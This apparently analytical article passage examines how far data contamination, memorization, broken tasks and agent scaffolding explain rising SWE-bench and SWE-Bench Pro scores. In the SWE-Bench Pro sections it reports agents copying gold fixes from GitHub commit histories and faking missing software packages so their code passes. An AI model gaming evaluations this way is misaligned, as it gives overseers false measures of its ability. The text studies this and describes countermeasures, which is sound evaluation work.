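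The February results also don't include the models that score above 90% on Verified. The team has since moved to larger, less frequent batches, starting with 110 tasks from March to May 2026, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*. That batch is already too old to be a clean test of Claude Opus 5, whose knowledge cutoff is May 2026.

### Private code in SWE-Bench Pro

Unpublished code doesn't go stale in this way. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Scale AI built partly from unpublished code it bought from startups. The rest comes from public projects under the GPL and similar "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a changed version of the code to share it on the same terms.

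| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Access | GPT-5 (high effort) | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 copyleft projects | Open to everyone | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 copyleft projects | Kept private for later checks | None reported | None reported |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 startup codebases | Kept private | 15.7% | 9.1% |

Deng and colleagues argue that copyleft licences make companies less likely to train on the public projects, but this works only if companies respect the licences. The held-out set has the same weakness, because its fixes are also in public repositories. A model that did much worse on the held-out set than on the public one might have trained on the published benchmark tasks, but similar scores wouldn't show that it hadn't trained on the repositories' code. Only the commercial set rules out training on either the tasks or the code, as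 long as the startups' code stays private.

GPT-5 scored 26 points lower on the commercial set than on the public one, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 34 points lower. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of business codebases. Contamination could also contribute, but startup code probably has fewer familiar patterns and less documentation than popular open-source projects, so models would struggle more with it even if they had seen neither in training.

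The gap may also come from how the researchers ran the tests. OpenAI gives 23.3% as the early score of frontier models on the public set, far below the 41.8% that Deng and colleagues list for GPT-5. The best score on the commercial set is 17.8%, from Claude Opus 4.1. If the commercial results come from the same early runs as the 23.3%, the real gap between the sets is closer to six points than to 26.

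The commercial set is more useful for comparing models. GPT-4o resolved 3.6% of its tasks (about 10) and GPT-5 resolved 15.7% (about 43). The best submissions to the Verified leaderboard using these models scored 47.2% and 71.8%. The gain on private code was about half as large in percentage points.

However, percentage points are a poor way to compare gains when one benchmark is much harder than the other. The odds of success, meaning the number of tasks resolved for each one failed, rose about fivefold on the commercial set and less than threefold on Verified. The fivefold figure is rough because GPT-4o resolved so few of the private tasks, and the Verified submissions used different scaffolds. Still, models clearly improved a great deal on code they could not have memorized.

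### The rise on the public set

Frontier models' scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). OpenAI doesn't say which models or scaffolds produced the two figures. If the starting score were the 43.6% that Deng and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rise would be about 37 points instead of 57, so differences in setup could account for a large part of it. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety says it reproduced OpenAI's GPT-5.4 result in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to validate its own setup.

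Verbatim memorization seems to be a smaller problem on SWE-Bench Pro than on Verified. OpenAI ran its 15-turn probe on Pro and found recall "significantly rarer and less egregious", and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. This is partly because Pro's gold patches are longer, averaging 107 changed lines across four files, while 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines. A model could remember the important part of a 107-line patch and still fail to reproduce the whole patch.

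Agents that look up the answer may have had a greater effect. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one frontier model had copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 it failed account for about 16 points on the public set, although a few of those failures could be chance.

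Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. When its researchers blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and only 15 of its failures became passes. Random variation would change results in both directions, so most of the drop must come from blocking the leaks. The net loss of 171 passes would be 23 percentage points on a set of 731 tasks.

If newer agents look up fixes more often than older ones, this can make the yearly improvement look larger than it is, and comparing scores alone can't separate looked-up fixes from skill.

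Faulty tasks make the rise even harder to interpret. In its July audit, OpenAI used software to flag suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed the flagged tasks, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, less than five months after making it.

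A model that scores 80.3% resolves about 587 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. A similar calculation on Verified raised the suspicion that models remembered what the hidden tests required. Here, weak tests are a simpler possible explanation, because OpenAI also counts a task as broken if its tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, which could account for almost all of the 75 without any memorization.

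### The repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, released a repaired public set in October 2026. They had AI agents check every task, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the problems the agents flagged in their final checks. If a hidden test required something missing from the instructions, the engineers added it. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or fix, then tried to solve the task from the new text alone. The researchers kept the repair only if that solution passed.

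They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. The total of 480 repaired or removed tasks is much higher than OpenAI's estimate because it includes 228 in which they repaired only the grading software or a detail of the test environment. The other 252 are 34% of the original set, close to the figure from OpenAI's engineers.

Some tasks still leaked their solutions in a benchmark designed to resist contamination. Deng and colleagues based the written requirements partly on the gold patches and tests, and some requirements revealed too much of the solution. In a task from the email program Tutanota, the instructions specified which block of code to update in which function. The repaired text describes only how the program should handle the error. Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks in which leakage was the main problem.

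The researchers also stopped agents from looking up fixes. While an agent works, it can connect only to the model that runs it, and the repository contains no later history. They then apply the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project, so that changes outside the patch can't affect the grade. Some agents had faked missing software packages to get their code to pass.

Under these conditions, the best systems solve almost everything. The last column is for a "Hard" subset of 51 tasks.

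| Model | All 642 tasks | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

The researchers changed the instructions and the grading and removed the tasks they could not fix, so the rise from 80.3% to 99.4% does not measure progress. But the removals alone don't explain the high scores. If Opus 5 had failed all 89 removed tasks, it would still have resolved 87% of the original 731.

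Looking up fixes can't explain these near-perfect scores, but memorization might. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the repositories and their fixes are older than the models, and that the precautions they took don't remove what a model learned in training. The scores therefore don't show how well the same systems would do on code that wasn't in their training data.

Some of the repairs suggest that the models were working from the instructions instead of from memory. One task, from the security scanner Vuls, involves listing the applications on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test requires the name of its folder without ".app", so "Sample.app" becomes "Sample". The original instructions didn't mention removing ".app", and every system failed, although a model that remembered the original code could have passed. Once the engineers added the missing detail, all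 five systems they tested solved the task.

The same happened with other tasks. Dan and colleagues describe 27 repairs to instructions, including 18 to tasks that every system had failed. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Memory is least likely to have helped on tasks that every system failed, so we can learn little from them about the tasks that models passed from the start. Repairing the 276 commercial tasks in the same way and running the same systems on them would be a direct check.

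## How much of the yearly improvement contamination could explain

Contamination can't explain the whole rise in SWE-bench scores, because newer models also do better on private code that they could not have memorized. The share it does explain depends on how much the score inflation it causes has grown, if at all. No single experiment has tracked this inflation from 2023 to 2026, so any estimate has to combine results from several.

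### Splitting a score into two parts

A model's resolve rate R is the sum of P, the rate it would reach without contamination, and I, the inflation:

R = P + I

I = share of exposed tasks × added chance of passing an exposed task

For an older model (1) and a newer model (2), contamination accounts for this share of the rise:

share of the rise = (I₂ − I₁) ÷ (R₂ − R₁)

Suppose the fixes for 70% of the tasks were in the training data of both an older and a newer model, and training on a fix raises a model's chance of passing that task by ten percentage points. Contamination then raises each model's score by seven points. If the models would score 30% and 60% without it, their published scores are 37% and 67%. The rise is 30 points either way, so contamination explains none of it.

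If training on a fix adds 20 points to the newer model's chance of solving that task, contamination inflates the model's score by 14 points, to 74%, and explains seven points of the 37-point rise, or 19%. If it adds only five points, the newer model scores 63.5% and the published rise is only 26.5 points. Contamination's share of the rise is then negative, which means that it has hidden part of the improvement.

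P rises with skill at fixing bugs, but also with better agent software, more computing per task and practice on similar tasks. Even if contamination explains only a small share of the yearly improvement, the rest isn't necessarily all general ability.

Three estimates of contamination's share give very different answers:

| Scores compared | Source of the inflation estimate | Rise, in points | Growth in inflation, in points | Share of the rise |
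|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.2% to 80.9% | Largest drop after renaming | 47.7 | 11.2 | 23% |
| 47.2% to 76.8% | Removal of exposed tasks | 29.6 | −7.2 | None |
| 74.9% to 80.9% | Nearly impossible tasks | 6.0 | Up to 6.2 | Up to all of it |

### An estimate from renaming

GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and the best published score in February 2026 was 80.9%. When Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories, the largest drop in a model's score on all 500 tasks was 11.2 points, for GPT-5.4-mini. If contamination added nothing to the 2024 score and 11.2 points to the 2026 score, it would explain 23% of the 47.7-point rise.

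It is unrealistic to assume that contamination added nothing to GPT-4o's score. In the prefix-completion test by Liang and colleagues, GPT-4o exactly reproduced at least one changed piece of code on 18% of the tasks, so some of its successes may have come from memory. If contamination inflated its score by five points, the share of the yearly improvement that contamination could explain falls to 13%.

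The 11.2-point drop is also an unreliable estimate for the end of the period, because GPT-5.4-mini resolved only 46.8% of the tasks before the changes. Nobody has published the same test on a model that scores 80.9%. If such a model lost the same proportion of its successes as GPT-5.4-mini did, its score would drop by 19 points and contamination would explain 41% of the rise. But DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which started much closer to that level at 72.8%, lost only 6.0 points, and a drop of that size would explain 13% of the rise.

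Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall. If it lost nothing on the other 200, its score on all 500 would fall by 8.6 points.

The size of a drop also depends on how an agent works. On the original code, DeepSeek averaged 46 actions per task, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4-mini. After the changes, DeepSeek often ran small pieces of code to see how the repository behaved, while GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched files. Chen and colleagues suggest that more exploration helps an agent make up for the missing names. Thorough exploration may therefore keep the drop small for an agent that has memorized many fixes, while an agent that has memorized none may still lose a lot if it explores very little.

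The drop also includes the effect of names that are harder to understand, so the 23% estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. However, models may still reproduce some memorized fixes in a disguised repository.

For contamination to explain half of the rise, it would have to inflate the newer model's score by about 24 points more than the older model's. The newer model would have to pass 119 more tasks than the older one purely because it had trained on their fixes. None of the renaming results on the full set shows an effect close to that size.

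### An estimate from removing exposed tasks

For GPT-4o and Claude 4, Wu and colleagues report these results before and after removing exposed tasks:

| Tasks | GPT-4o | Claude 4 | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 236 of 500 (47.2%) | 384 of 500 (76.8%) | 29.6 |
| Remaining after removal | 43 of 129 (33.3%) | 122 of 174 (70.1%) | 36.8 |

Scores rose more on the remaining tasks. At face value, inflation fell from 13.9 points to 6.7, so contamination explains none of the improvement and made it look smaller than it was.

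A change in the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't seem to be the reason. Among tasks that reviewers expected to take 15 minutes to an hour, the rise was 35.6 points before removal and 43.3 after.

A more serious problem is that the two models have different sets of remaining tasks, because BenchChecker reclassified at least 45 tasks as unexposed for Claude 4. If Claude 4's 174 tasks consisted of GPT-4o's 129 plus another 45, and Claude 4 resolved all 45, it would have resolved 77 of the 129 shared tasks, or 59.7%. The rise on the shared tasks would then be 26.4 points, compared with 29.6 on the full set, so contamination would explain 3.2 points, or 11% of the full-set rise.

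Most of the rise remains even under that extreme assumption. However, the assumption doesn't account for possible exposure of the 129 shared tasks. With so few tasks left, the apparent fall in inflation could also be due to chance, so the results fit constant inflation about as well as shrinking inflation.

The share that contamination could explain also depends on where the comparison starts. Claude 3 resolved 15.8% of all the tasks and 9.4% of the remaining tasks. This 6.4-point gap is almost the same as Claude 4's, so contamination would explain less than 1% of the 61-point rise between the two Claude models. But between Claude 3 and GPT-4o, the gap grew by 7.4 points while the score rose by 31.4, so the same method gives a share of 24% for that earlier period.

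The gap is widest for models with middling scores, reaching 15.6 points for DeepSeek-V3, which resolved 42.0% of the tasks. Inflation could rise and then fall in this way as models improve, but the pattern could also appear without contamination, just because the remaining tasks are harder. A model that fails or passes almost everything can't have a large gap between any two sets of tasks. The 24% share for the earlier stretch could therefore come entirely from difficulty.

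### The last six points

The case that contamination had a large effect is much stronger for the six months before OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. The best published score rose six points in that time, from 74.9% to 80.9%, or 30 tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If a model passed all 31 from memory and the earlier record holder had passed none, score inflation would have grown by 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole gain.

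However, GPT-5.2 passed the 31 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 set the score of 80.9%. OpenAI did not report how many of those tasks Opus 4.5 or the earlier record holder passed. If Opus 4.5 passed all 31 and the earlier model passed 15, contamination could explain 16 tasks, or 3.2 points, which is about half of the gain. Some of these successes may also have been good guesses.

The share looks large partly because the gain is small. The same 6.2 points would be only 13% of the rise since August 2024.

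Scores have since risen much higher, and models now pass more of the faulty tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks in which OpenAI found faults. If it passed 67 of them only from memory and GPT-4o had passed none, contamination would explain 13.4 points of a 63.8-point rise, or 21%. Any help from memory on the other 418 tasks would raise that share, and any required details that Opus 5 guessed or worked out from the repository would lower it.

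### More recall but a smaller gap

Researchers disagree about whether contamination is rising or falling. Liang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced part of the fix exactly on 12.1% of tasks, while Claude 4 Opus did so on 31.6%. OpenAI says that gains on Verified increasingly reflect exposure in training. But Wu and colleagues found that removing exposed tasks affected newer models less than older ones, and concluded that the benchmark can still show real trends in performance.

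Both sets of measurements can be right, because a model can recall a fix that it doesn't need:

inflation from recall = share of tasks remembered × chance of failing them without memory

Combining the two experiments gives a rough estimate. The table uses the exact-match rate as the share remembered, and the failure rate on BenchChecker's remaining tasks as the chance of failing without memory.

| Model | Tasks with an exact match | Failure rate on remaining tasks | Estimated inflation, in points |
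|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% | 48.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 21.4% | 29.9% | 6.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 31.6% | 33.3% | 10.5 |

Exact recall rose by more than three quarters between the two Sonnet models, but the estimated score inflation grew by only 0.6 points, because Claude 4 Sonnet was better able to solve the issues without remembering the fixes. The models' best submissions improved by 14 points, so contamination would explain about 4% of that improvement.

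Contamination could explain a larger share of the gain for Claude 4 Opus. Its estimated inflation is 4.7 points higher than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its best submission scored 10.4 points higher, so the share would be 45%. Opus is a larger model than Sonnet, so the comparison between the two years is not like for like. But it shows that contamination could explain a large part of a gain if recall grows faster than skill.

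These estimates are probably too high for all three models, because many exact matches cover only part of a fix and the remaining tasks are harder than average. Counting memorized fixes that a model reproduces in different words would raise the estimates.

Part of the fall in BenchChecker's gap may also come from the 45 reclassified tasks and not from the models.

OpenAI's GPT models showed no growth in exact recall, and Liang and colleagues suggest that companies may differ in how they select training data or design models. If recall were the main cause of rising scores, OpenAI's models should have improved less than Anthropic's. But OpenAI's best submissions rose by 21 points between GPT-4o and o3, compared with 14 points between Claude 3.5 and Claude 4. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI started from a lower score and Liang and colleagues did not run the prefix-completion test on o3.

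The sources also disagree partly because they cover different periods. The newest models in the recall test came out in May 2025, and the newest in Wu and colleagues' comparison is GPT-5, from August 2025. OpenAI made its claim in February 2026, after scores had passed 80%. OpenAI also wrote that Verified had given a strong signal of progress early on, which agrees with Wu and colleagues about the years they studied.

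Contamination may matter more at high scores, because once a model can pass most of the sound tasks, many of its remaining failures are on tasks whose tests require a detail the task description doesn't state. OpenAI says it found evidence that models which saw a problem in training are more likely to pass it because they know such details. Contamination could therefore explain little of the rise up to mid-2025 and much more of the gains after that.

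Neither the recall test nor the BenchChecker comparison can confirm this, because neither includes a model that scored above 80%. The best evidence about a stronger model comes from Anthropic's own screen, in which flagged problems accounted for at most about a quarter of Claude Mythos Preview's 13-point lead over Opus 4.6.

### Other reasons for rising scores

Better agent software may explain as much of the rise as contamination does. GPT-4o scored 33.2% with Agentless in August 2024, but its best leaderboard submission reached 47.2%. That 14-point difference is 29% of the rise from 33.2% to 80.9%, which is larger than contamination's share under the renaming estimate. Some of the difference may come from more compute or from updates to GPT-4o.

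The software around the model still affected scores when the models were stronger. Six of the ten best submissions in October 2025 used Claude 4 Sonnet, and their scores ranged from 70.4% to 76.8%. That 6.4-point range is wider than the 6-point gain, from 74.9% to 80.9%, that OpenAI describes as slow progress.

Adding even one feature to the agent software can raise scores. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) cites a result by Shen and colleagues, whose agents store what they learn from each part of a job and reuse it later. On Verified, this raised the average resolve rate by 4.7 points over ordinary agents. This memory is part of the agent software and is unrelated to remembering fixes from training.

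Running a model inside simple software can also raise its score. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* reports that models did substantially better inside mini-SWE-agent, where OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano resolved up to 31% of a sample of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

Using more computing power per task also raises scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested models on METR's own tasks and found that all of them did better when they could read and write more text, though most stopped improving well before the limit. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, so developers can afford to spend more on each task.

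In the renaming experiment, DeepSeek-v4-Flash read about 16 times as much text per task as GPT-5.4-mini on the original code, and its resolve rate was 26 percentage points higher. The models also differ in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the extra reading. But a leaderboard that lists only resolve rates would not show the difference in computing.

Practice on the task format is harder to separate from skill. A model trained on issues and fixes from other projects may learn to find the relevant file quickly, keep its patch small and run the existing tests without ever seeing a benchmark task. In the formula, this raises P rather than I. A buyer might still be disappointed if the model is much worse at work that doesn't begin with a clear bug report and end with automatic tests.

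Tests for contamination can't detect practice on tasks in SWE-bench's format, because that practice also helps with new tasks in the same format. A better check is to compare progress on SWE-bench with progress on tasks that researchers built in a different way.

### Faster progress on SWE-bench than on METR's tasks

Kwa and colleagues made such a comparison using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The researchers estimated it with this formula:

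chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts the result into a probability of success, which is 50% when t equals h.

METR's own set has 170 software and research tasks, ranging from choices that take a second or two to projects that take many hours. The horizon of 2024 models doubled about every 143 days on these tasks and about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the horizons, in minutes, of the six models that Kwa and colleagues compared.

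| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks and about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Growing contamination or practice on the SWE-bench format could produce such a difference. Kwa and colleagues offer another explanation, that errors in the time estimates for SWE-bench tasks exaggerate the trend.

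For its own tasks, METR mostly used the times of people who had completed them. For SWE-bench tasks, it used the geometric mean of the time range that OpenAI's reviewers had chosen. A task expected to take under 15 minutes counted as 3.9 minutes, and one expected to take one to four hours counted as 120 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues then had people attempt six of the tasks. Four from the quickest group took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33 minutes. Two from the group of one to four hours took about 132 minutes on average. The long tasks therefore took about as long as estimated, while the quick ones took more than eight times as long.

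The reviewers had in mind an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code, while METR's contractors were usually new to it. On a small set of METR's own internal tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Getting to know a project probably lengthens a five-minute fix by a larger proportion than a two-hour one.

If the time estimates for easy tasks are too short, weak models' horizons come out too low, because those models pass mainly easy tasks. The rise from weak to stronger models then looks too steep.

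A rough calculation suggests that this error is large enough to explain the whole difference. The estimated time grows from 3.9 minutes in the quick group to 120 minutes in the long group, or about five doublings, while the measured time grows from 33 to 132 minutes, or two doublings. If the same relation holds for all the tasks, a horizon that doubles every 70 days in estimated time doubles about every 173 days in measured time, which is slower than the 143 days on METR's own tasks.

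Six timed tasks are too few to settle the question. If the quick fixes had typically taken half as long as these four did, the corrected figure would be about 116 days, and SWE-bench progress would still look somewhat faster. Kwa and colleagues also did not time any tasks from the 15-minute to 1-hour group, the largest in Verified. They did not test for contamination either, so it could still have contributed.

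With the same correction, Claude 3 Opus would have a horizon of about 18 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and o1 about 93 minutes. Both are between two and three times as long as the same model's horizon on METR's tasks. Steady inflation would produce this pattern, because it would raise every model's result but leave the trend nearly the same. The pattern could also arise if the tasks are easier for models than their human times suggest, perhaps because models already know Django and the contractors had to learn it. The comparison ends with o1, so it can't show whether the two trends stayed similar as SWE-bench scores rose above 80%.
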